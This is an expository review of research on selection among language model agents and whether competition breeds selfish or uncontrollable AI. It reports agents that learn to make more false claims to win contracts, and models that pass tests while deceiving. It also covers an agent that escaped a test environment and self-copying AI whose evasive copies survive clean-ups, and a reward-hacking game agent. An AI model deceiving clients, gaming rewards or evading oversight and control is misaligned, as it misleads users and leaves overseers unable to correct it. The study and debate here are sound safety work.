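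Suppose a planning agent wins the first step with a bid of 2, and a calculating agent wins the second with a bid of 3, which it pays to the planner. If the calculator's answer is correct, it earns a reward of 10. The planner then gains 3 − 2 = 1 and the calculator gains 10 − 3 = 7, so part of the reward reaches an agent that only did an earlier step. If the answer is wrong, the calculator loses 3. Calculators that keep failing go bankrupt, and a planner whose plans no other agent can use soon has no buyers.

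Starting with agents that could each write only short passages, this market raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 15.9 to 57.0 percent in its best run with the model Llama-3.1-8B. The same model working alone, without the length limits, has an official score of 51.9 percent. Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system in a test on financial research:

| Version of the market | Average accuracy |
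|---|---|
| Complete | 52.5% |
| No auctions | 48.0% |
| No altered copies of wealthy agents | 33.5% |
| No corrected versions of bankrupt agents | 26.0% |

The auctions helped, but replacing agents mattered more. When the system rewrote a bankrupt agent's prompt, it tried to correct what had gone wrong, unlike the blind rewriting in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment. Quality rose mainly because correct results earned money, which trade alone would not guarantee. If the final reward did not depend on correctness, the auctions would pass that flaw back to every earlier agent.

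In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) studied five agents, each running on a different small model. The agents used energy on every token and gained it by answering questions correctly. An agent shut down when its energy ran out, though another agent could revive it with a donation. The agents knew these rules, including how much energy tokens used, and remembered their last ten rounds.

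When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, 38 percent of the questions the agents attempted were hard. Without memory, this rose to 57 percent, and their results varied more. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the agents used their past results to judge risks. This was learning rather than selection, because no agent left copies and no new agent replaced one that shut down. The two largest models still ran out of energy in every run, since they wrote more and used more energy per token. On average, one lasted 14 of the 30 rounds and the other 5, while the three smaller models always lasted to the end.

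## Language model agents that imitate the successful, and what happens to cooperation

Pilgrim and colleagues did not tell their agents the rules that decided which of them went bankrupt. In the earlier *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) told their agents the rules, including that the richer half would survive, and let newcomers read the survivors' strategies. They wanted to know whether such a population would learn to cooperate. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but other researchers have built on the design.

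Twelve agents play a donor game, starting with 10 units each. In every round the program pairs them up and makes one member of each pair the donor. The donor gives up as much as it likes, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The roles alternate. After 12 rounds the six richest agents survive and six newcomers replace the others. Each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and scores, then writes its own modified version. The game runs for ten generations.

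Everyone finishes with 10 units if nobody gives anything, while the average is 30,720 if every donor gives everything. But no two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never return a favour, and giving benefits the donor only if it earns a reputation. Donors therefore see what share of its units the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the agent who received that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

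For example, suppose an agent gives away half of its 10 units and then meets a donor who has 20. If the donor gives half regardless of what the agent did, the agent ends up with 5 + 20 = 25 units, but it would have had 30 if it had kept its 10. If the donor gives only to agents that gave, a generous agent still gets 25 and a selfish one is left with 10, so survival favours generosity only in this second case.

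### Opposite outcomes for different models

Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models. Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash they rose only slightly on average, and several promising runs crashed. One Claude strategy from the first generation opened by giving 40 percent, and one from the tenth opened with 62 percent. The equivalent GPT-4o strategies opened with 20 and 6 percent.

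Two of the five Claude runs also failed. Agents in those runs gave 44 and 47 percent on average in the first generation, compared with 50, 53 and 54 percent in the runs that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold of initial generosity below which cooperation can't develop, though five runs are too few to locate it.

They also caution that a bias in rewriting could explain part of the difference between models. In the best run of each model, Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while GPT-4o newcomers were often less so. The experiment had no neutral version like the one Pilgrim and colleagues later ran, so it can't separate this bias from selection. There is also some sign of selection. In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors had given more than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

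### Hundreds of agents in three games

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger populations in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They used three games of 20 rounds each. In each round, every player either cooperates or defects, and sees only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 unit, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the whole group. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In the collective risk game, everyone gets 2 if at least half the group contributes, and those who don't contribute also keep 1. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that grows back, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. If everyone defects, the stock runs out after one round and never grows back.

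Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies in advance. The researchers asked for "Collective" strategies with words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and for "Selfish" ones with words such as "opportunistic". Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The models produced 512 programs for every combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total. No language model was used after that, so simulating large populations took little compute.

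Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant of one model and attitude. In each generation, every assistant played four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then looked at one other user, picked at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own)))

where π is a user's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is the strength of selection, which they set to 1. Users couldn't see one another's programs, so anyone who switched drew a new program at random from the matching set. Mutation occasionally changed a user's model or attitude.

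Suppose a user with a payoff of 0.4 looks at one with 0.6. The chance that the first copies the second is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55 percent. If the second looked at the first instead, the chance of copying would be 45 percent. A single comparison therefore favors the more successful type only slightly, but a type that kept this advantage would grow from 1 percent of the population to half in just under 50 generations, and each simulation ran for 2,000. With gaps this small, the difference between the two chances is almost proportional to the difference in payoff, so the replicator equation is a good approximation.

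The populations ended up with these mixtures, averaged over 100 runs:

| Percent of users | Public goods, groups of 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Collective risk, groups of 4 | Collective risk, groups of 64 | Common pool, groups of 4 | Common pool, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Collective | 13 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude, Selfish | 24 | 8 | 31 | 5 | 1 | 38 |
| Gemini, Collective | 17 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 43 | 5 |
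| Gemini, Selfish | 27 | 16 | 13 | 6 | 41 | 14 |
| GPT, Collective | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT, Selfish | 9 | 65 | 38 | 80 | 2 | 29 |
| All Collective users | 40 | 11 | 18 | 9 | 56 | 19 |
| **Welfare score** | 65 | 4 | 57 | 23 | 91 | 15 |

The welfare score is 0 for the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100 for the highest. In the public goods game, it equals the percentage of choices that were contributions, so players contributed 65 percent of the time in groups of four and 4 percent in groups of 64. In the collective risk game, the lowest total occurs when contributions fall just short of the threshold and are wasted. A group of 64 in which nobody contributed would score 24, so the evolved populations did no better than if nobody had contributed.

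The spread of Selfish strategies doesn't always lower welfare. When Willis and colleagues raised the selection strength β to 4, the share of Collective users in the common pool game with groups of four fell from 56 to 12 percent, but the welfare score rose from 91 to 94. At that setting, 87 percent of users had Gemini's Selfish strategies, which manage the stock well in small groups. In groups of 64, stronger selection lowered welfare in two of the games and left it almost unchanged in the third.

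### Why large groups lost cooperation

Willis and colleagues think group selection protected cooperation in groups of four. If 40 percent of users are Collective, a user's three groupmates are all Collective 6.4 percent of the time, and such groups do very well. With 63 groupmates, this almost never happens. But the mixtures hardly changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which should have evened out most of the luck in who their groupmates were. Because groups are random, Collective and Selfish users also have the same mix of groupmates on average, so relatedness in Hamilton's sense is about zero.

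The design of the games is a likelier explanation. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. A single refusal is also much more noticeable in a small group. Suppose three players contribute in the first round and afterwards only if all the others contributed in the previous round, which is roughly how Gemini's Collective strategies play. Over 20 rounds, a fourth player earns 40 by always contributing but only 21.5 by never contributing (2.5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19).

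Such strict players can't sustain cooperation in large groups. If one player in ten never contributes, the chance that a strict player's groupmates are all willing is 73 percent in a group of four, but about 0.1 percent in a group of 64. Players who contribute as long as half the others do can tolerate a few refusers, but they make refusing profitable. A lone refuser among 63 of them earns 2.97 per round, while each of the others earns 1.97.

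Population size is different from group size and can have the opposite effect. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five newer models play a collective risk game in groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, a disaster may destroy everything the players have kept. The researchers measured what each model earned in different groups, then calculated which model would spread under the same imitation formula.

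When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped contributing in the last round. Group members succeed or fail together, so whoever contributes less can expect to earn more than the others. With a 90 percent risk of disaster, the models that selection favoured reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for models picked at random. When a population of 30 formed random groups of six and the risk was 50 or 90 percent, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its fair share. Agents in this larger population could also copy members of groups that had succeeded, so a model that made its own group more likely to fail was at a disadvantage. When the risk was only 10 percent, Qwen3-235B did best in both populations.

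Huynh and colleagues also set β to 1, but their payoffs run up to 40, so an agent copies another that is 2 units ahead with 88 percent probability. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that larger payoffs strengthen selection under this rule. The two studies therefore tested very different strengths of selection.

### Repeated meetings and the starting mixture

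Imitation is more likely to spread cooperation when the same agents meet many times. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Each pair played 1,000 rounds. A population of twelve agents then went through a Moran process until one attitude took over. In some versions, each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed.

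| Runs in which aggressive agents took over | 4 of 12 aggressive at start | The same, with errors | 8 of 12 aggressive at start | The same, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

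The payoffs explain why cooperative agents could overcome an aggressive majority. When Claude's strategies played without errors, an aggressive agent and a cooperative one each earned about 1.9 per round against each other. Two aggressive agents earned 1.0 each, and two cooperative agents earned almost 3 each. In a population with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral, an aggressive agent therefore averages about 1.3 and a cooperative one about 2.2. Cooperative agents lose little to aggressive ones because they soon stop cooperating with them.

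Errors removed most of this advantage when aggressive agents started in the majority. The wording of the request also mattered. The table covers strategies that the models wrote from a direct description of the game. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote strategies for a realistic scenario instead, aggressive agents took over in 77 percent of runs with errors and an initial aggressive majority, more than expected without selection.

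Repeated meetings may also explain why results for GPT-4o appear to conflict. Its populations became less generous in the donor game, but *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* reports that cooperation lasted through 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks. The stability of that cooperation depended heavily on the network's structure. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

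The starting mixture matters most when agents cooperate only if enough others do. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies kept welfare high until their share of the group fell to around 40 percent, when welfare collapsed.

### Reputation and punishment

To cooperate, agents that don't meet again need information about one another's past behaviour. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the donor game's record from three steps to one, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and no longer grew among Gemini agents. A one-step record shows that an agent refused to give, but not whether the intended recipient had been selfish. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) argues that purely self-interested agents will cooperate in such a game only if they can build this kind of indirect reciprocity, and studies public gossip as a way to build it.

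Agents must also use the information well. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that, in group games, under every stable cooperative rule, players help when everyone in the group has a good reputation and stop when even one member has a bad one. It concludes that current language models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation reliably.

Harsh punishment can be just as damaging. In another version of the donor game, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents punished in 0.06 percent of encounters, and their average resources increased. Gemini agents punished in 14 percent of encounters and ended up much poorer than they did without the option to punish.

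### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Competition can also change agents when none are replaced. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language model agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each of the two bidders has a private profile of its real abilities. A client, played by another language model, chooses between them based only on what they say. An auditor model that can see the profiles identifies false claims. After one session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions.

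These are the results when the original instructions didn't mention deception:

| Model | Contracts won, before → after | Turns with a false claim, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |

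After rewriting their instructions, all six models won more contracts and made false claims in more of their turns, although nobody had asked them to deceive. They had already made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions before the rewriting, so it increased a behavior that was already common. Measuring how much of the increase came from competition would also require agents that rewrote their instructions without learning who had won.

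No bidder in the experiment lost its place, and none got its instructions from a successful bidder, so the experiment doesn't show selection. In the Price equation, the whole change would fall in the second term. Ying and colleagues still call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. Testing that would require adding a few honest bidders to a population of deceivers, which the experiment didn't do.

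When Ying and colleagues told agents to aim for honesty as they rewrote their instructions, Gemini won every contract and made false claims in only about 40 percent of its turns. But the auditor counted more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after unguided rewriting, so these agents weren't honest either. Deceptive strategies did transfer better in at least one case. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won every contract after rewriting its instructions to deceive, but only 67 percent after rewriting them to be honest.

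A test of selection would start with a mixture of truthful and deceptive bidders, keep their instructions fixed, and replace those that lost contracts with copies of those that won. It could also let clients find out whether the winner was able to do the work and tell other clients. A deceptive bidder could then lose later contracts. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture such long-term effects of reputation.

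## Commercial AI models: controlled breeding or natural selection?

Researchers wrote the rules for all the populations of language model agents described so far. Commercial AI models compete for real customers under rules that no single person or company sets. Some biologists and AI researchers fear that this competition will favour systems that harm people. Others reply that people breed AI models, much as they breed dogs, and can keep choosing harmless ones.

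### Copying and competition among commercial models

What a new model inherits depends on how its developers make it. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further, usually for a particular task. The new model starts from all of its parent's weights, so *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) treats repeated fine-tuning as a family tree. In distillation, a new model learns from text that an older one produced, much as in Hintze's reproduction by teaching. A model trained from scratch has no parent in this sense, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts it as inheriting too, because developers reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. Some inheritance is accidental, since text written by language models ends up in the training data of later ones, as Dalla Riva (2026) notes in *Task Ecologies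 and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. Some models leave far more descendants than others. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 children, of which five were fine-tuned and the rest were compressed versions. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, and Granite's other 128 descendants all came from those two. Luck or publicity could explain these differences as well as any inherited trait.

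Siblings in these trees resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. Suppose a parent's description lists ten traits and each child changes two. If the changes are random, a child shares eight traits with its parent but only about six with a sibling. If all the developers make the same two changes, siblings share all ten with each other. Laufer and colleagues found common trends towards more permissive licences, English-only models and shorter documentation. They compared the models' labels and documentation, though, so siblings may behave less alike than their descriptions suggest.

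Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand or developers' habits cause these trends. Either way, a consistent change from parent to child belongs in the second term of the Price equation, not in the selection term.

On Hugging Face, a new model doesn't push out an old one, because an unused file takes up only storage. Models that a company runs for its customers also need processors. When the company withdraws a model, it can use the processors for a successor, an unrelated product or research. The company decides, but customers influence the decision through what they pay for, and regulators through what they allow.

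A failed product can also survive by imitating a successful one. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which lost its users as websites stopped working properly in it. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022 and moved to Edge, a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system has selfish intentions, so software that leaves someone without a job often qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also applies the word to AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable ones.

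His first premise is that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. The systems will vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones through copying, modification or imitation. Some kinds will spread faster than others because suppliers keep improving what sells and competitors copy it.

He then argues that selection may override the intentions of careful developers, because if some hold back for safety, others can take shortcuts and overtake them. As evidence, he points to the change from programs like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using rules people could inspect, to neural networks that largely teach themselves. The newer systems perform better, but their developers understand them less well and don't always foresee what they can do.

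The third premise is that harmful traits can help a system spread. A system that only appears useful will find buyers, just as a useful one will. A system deeply embedded in a company's daily work is harder to switch off. Systems with weaker constraints also have more options. An agent told only to avoid getting caught can take profitable illegal opportunities that an agent told never to break the law must pass up.

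How much this matters depends on enforcement. Suppose an illegal opportunity is worth 40 and the fine is 200. If the authorities catch 10 percent of offenders, breaking the law earns 40 − 20 = 20 on average, and the less constrained agent earns more. If they catch more than 20 percent, breaking the law loses money on average, so an agent that does it only when it is profitable has no advantage.

Finally, Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind cooperation in nature won't protect people. AI systems far more capable than people would gain little from exchanging favours with us. Kin selection would lead AI systems to help one another, since they are much more closely related to each other than to us. Under group selection, a group of AI systems would leave people out unless people added something to the group. The reciprocity and group selection arguments therefore don't apply while AI lineages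 still depend on people to restore them.

Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent systems will be more moral. This requires that reasoning can discover moral truths, that acting on those truths would be good for people, and that AI systems would choose to act on them. He accepts that all three might be true but thinks it would be reckless to rely on them.

### The comparison with domestic animals

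In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that these conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Dogs also meet the conditions, and breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, often by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. This selection has made many dogs less selfish.

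Biologists usually consider a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates, while AI models are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. For example, OpenAI developed GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

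Hendrycks deliberately ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect the mechanism, but argue that it greatly affects predictions. They think Hendrycks shows that selection in the broad sense will act on AI, but then draws conclusions that follow only if no breeder is doing the selecting.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that AI development resembles typical Darwinian evolution. Organisms usually inherit from one or two parents and change in small, undirected steps, while AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes lineages. They think this weakens natural selection, though they acknowledge that bacteria often exchange genes across lineages too. According to an article republished by Stuff, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raise the more worrying possibility that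 a language model could work out what it needs to survive and copy itself, then find code that does it, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Borrowing between developers makes it harder to attribute a trait's success to one lineage, but it also lets the trait spread faster, whether it is good or bad for people.

Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. These systems would still be domesticated, because people would control their reproduction. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that selection under human control doesn't produce selfishness by default.

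### Whether deceptive systems could survive breeding

Breeders can remove only the traits they notice. An AI system that wanted to survive and understood how its developers select models might behave well until testing ended. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how it became selfish. For selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against the trait.

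This answers the case of a scheming system, but Hendrycks also describes deception that requires no scheme. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that people judge correct. If people hold a false belief, a model that agrees with it earns more reward than one that corrects it. Selection can favour such agreement from the start, as it favoured silence in the token market.

In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with his account of domestication, in which models spread because people like them. If a company keeps the model that customers rate highest, a false answer that pleases customers helps that model's lineage, at least until they discover the error.

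Boudry's other answer, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that AI companies retrain their models when they discover deceptive behaviour. He cites a writer who finds that models have scored better over time on alignment tests, which measure whether models act as people want. Domestication should raise these scores, but Hendrycks would also expect them to rise if models became better at passing tests, so the scores alone can't show whether models are being domesticated.

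### What competition between companies selects for

Boudry and Friederich recognise that a market can produce results none of its participants wants, and they ask whether competition could breed dangerous AI even though people make every decision. They point to aviation, which has become much safer despite strong competition. Passengers want to survive, regulators impose standards, and airlines investigate accidents. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

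These cases show that competition doesn't have to reduce safety if unsafe products cost their makers money. It does reduce quality when mistakes aren't penalized, as happened to accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market. The AI market could be closer to either situation. A plane crash is obvious and investigators can usually find its cause, but a wrong answer from an AI system may go unnoticed, and much of the harm may fall on people who never chose to use the system.

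Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences. General-purpose AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, so regulators may struggle to list the dangers in advance. They answer that developers and regulators will test for many kinds of misuse, which creates many selection pressures against harmful systems. AI models are also opaque, even to the people who build them. They compare developers to breeders, who improved plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But they also describe breeding experiments that went wrong, such as potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated.

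### The exchange in PNAS

In an April 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution "evolvable AI". Their breeder scenario is close to Boudry and Friederich's domestication, and their ecosystem scenario resembles a feral animal population, one that has escaped human control and breeds on its own. Müller and colleagues think some current methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a form of breeding because people chose the coding tests used to select which of its agents reproduce.

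They also see a danger in breeding itself. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape. But AI developers select for intelligence, which makes AI systems more able to deceive people and escape their control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

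Boudry answers that chess computers have improved for decades and now easily beat the best players, yet are no harder to control. Greater ability doesn't by itself create a wish to escape. But chess programs are a poor guide to more general systems. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that a chess program has a narrow goal and no conception of what it is. They expect developers to build systems that understand their own situation, because these will be more powerful.

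Boudry published a shortened version of his arguments in *PNAS* in July 2026. In their reply, Müller and colleagues added that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million uses. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, while a billion uses would produce about a thousand cases. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but replies that breeders have always had to judge by outward traits. The risk depends on how much harm a single failure can do, and a failure in a widely used AI system could affect far more people before anyone withdrew it than a poisonous potato variety would.

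### Imperfect control selects for escape

Antibiotics kill most bacteria, but the survivors tend to be resistant, and their descendants inherit the resistance. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect the same if people try to control self-copying AI and don't fully succeed. For example, suppose 100 of a million unwanted copies have inherited a trait that helps them avoid detection. Each clean-up deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones.

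| | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After clean-up 1 | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| After clean-up 2 | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| After clean-up 3 | 1 | 12 or 13 | 93% |

The evasive copies have taken over, but the population has nearly disappeared. These copies will spread if their number more than doubles between clean-ups, and die out if it less than doubles. Imperfect control can therefore succeed against copies that multiply slowly. Evasiveness would never have spread if every copy had been identical.

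Boudry agrees that escaped self-copying AI would be very hard to eradicate, but he expects an arms race, not a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He also expects well-behaved AI systems to help find the escaped ones. The record of computer viruses is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them copy themselves without variation, as he and Friederich note. Hackers usually supplied the improvements, so defenders have had little experience with viruses that evolve by themselves.

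An escaped population of AI systems would also descend from domesticated ancestors. A reader of Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs still wag their tails, and suggests that AI systems bred to be docile might stay largely docile after escaping. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, reports that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, but that some establish themselves there anyway.

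### Harm without selfishness

Boudry and Friederich mainly ask whether AI systems will become selfish, meaning that they will have their own survival as a goal, whatever their designers want. Hendrycks defines selfishness only by a system's effects, so the two sides can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is selfish. When Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that platforms might select AI systems for keeping users engaged or for evading filters, Boudry answered that any harm would come from the people who wanted those traits, as with tobacco companies that make cigarettes more addictive. This is a reasonable point about responsibility, but it doesn't make the systems less harmful.

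Serious harm doesn't require high intelligence either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of far more complex animals. It adds that people and AI systems share resources, so AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually take some that people need. *Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots that evolve could do significant harm with only the intelligence of an animal, particularly in large numbers. Boudry agrees that a virus can do great damage without wanting anything. The danger depends on whether such systems can multiply outside people's control, which a test for selfish goals wouldn't detect.

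### How much control people have over copying

Everyone in this debate agrees that AI systems that evolved without human control would be dangerous. They disagree about how close such systems are, which depends on how much control people have over copying now and how much they will keep.

Control is strongest when a company keeps a model's weights on its own computers, since nobody else can copy them without breaking in. Control is much weaker when the weights are published, because anyone can download, change and pass them on. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to medieval agriculture, in which thousands of farmers each chose their own seed and no one directed the overall process. He adds that breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single dangerous type.

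The family trees of models on Hugging Face fit both controlled breeding and natural selection. A person or company decided to make each new model, so the models weren't reproducing by themselves. But no one controls the population, and a developer who refuses to make a dangerous version can't stop someone else from making it. With many breeders, it is less likely that all models will become dangerous but more likely that at least one will.

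AI systems that copied themselves would remove even this control. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. For that to happen, copies would also have to keep running outside the laboratory, obtain computing power and pass on differences that affected their survival.

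Boudry maintains that people have completely controlled AI reproduction so far. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* objected that a system running on OpenAI's models had recently escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face without human direction. The incident shows that people can lose control of what AI agents do, but it isn't feral evolution, which would require a population that keeps reproducing and changing after it escapes.

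The two sides disagree less about the future than about the present. Boudry thinks self-copying AI will plausibly escape at some point, by accident or because someone releases it. The PNAS authors, according to Stuff, accept that catastrophe is less likely if people keep the kind of control that breeders have.

Boudry and Friederich suggest that very intelligent systems that escaped human control might plan their own development, as people now plan it for them. That would make the outcome less like natural selection but no safer for people, who would have lost the power to set the standard for selection. If many such systems competed for computing power, selection could still act among them, whatever each one planned.

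### Restricting replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's main recommendation is that people keep complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. In their reply to Boudry, they justify acting now with the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. During the COVID pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although by his account it prevented more clots than it caused.

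He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the most direct measure. Such a ban would have few drawbacks, because ordinary customers do not need software that copies itself without permission. Complete central control would have much greater drawbacks. It would have to cover every published model, including those people have already downloaded, and would end the open sharing on which Hugging Face depends.

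Partial control still helps before any copies escape, since each barrier reduces the number of chances to escape. It becomes less reliable once a varied population is reproducing, because the copies that get past it are the ones that multiply.

### Changing what succeeds

A second approach changes which systems do well without interfering with copying. Liability for harm, safety standards and better-informed customers would make dangerous systems less profitable. Boudry and Friederich explain aviation's safety record this way. The approach works only as well as people can measure what they want. Hendrycks describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled the same three targets, crashed into other boats and caught fire, yet scored higher than agents that followed the course.

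He therefore recommends combining several safeguards, including better training objectives, checks on what happens inside a model, and regulation. If three independent safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous systems, only one in a thousand of those systems gets past all three. But if all three rely on a system's outward behaviour, they may miss the same systems and together be little better than one. Checks inside the model are valuable partly because they are likely to fail in different cases.

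### Thresholds and lineage records

Rana and Singh propose that regulators assess whether an AI system, together with its tools and surroundings, could evolve. They list five properties to examine:

- whether it can create new copies or instances of itself
- whether prompts, memories, code or other changes persist and pass to later versions
- whether something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging models
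- whether rewards, sales, survival or other pressures favour some variants
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing

The first four closely match the conditions for selection, and the fifth affects how much damage selection could do. Developers of high-impact systems would have to meet fixed requirements before releasing them. Their agents couldn't obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a signature that the developer could revoke, and tests would check that the variant could be shut down.

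These requirements are more specific than the distinction between breeders and ecosystems, but Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much. For example, Pilgrim and colleagues' agents couldn't copy themselves, yet selection still lowered their accuracy. An assessor would need a rule for such cases. Rana and Singh also cite an agent that rewrites its own prompt and memory during a single run. This is learning, not selection, though the changes could matter later if other agents inherited them.

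They also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, merged models and other parts that pass from one version to the next. Such records would let investigators trace a harmful trait to its source and find the other systems that inherited it. But *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60 percent of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry.

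Researchers can recover some of the missing links by comparing weights, because a fine-tuned model's weights still bear traces of its parent's. But *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* assumes that every model in the tree is available and that each has only one parent. These assumptions fail when some versions are private or when models have been merged. Weights also don't record the prompts and memories that an agent inherited, so those lineages are lost unless someone records them at the time.

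## AI lineages that depend on people to restore them

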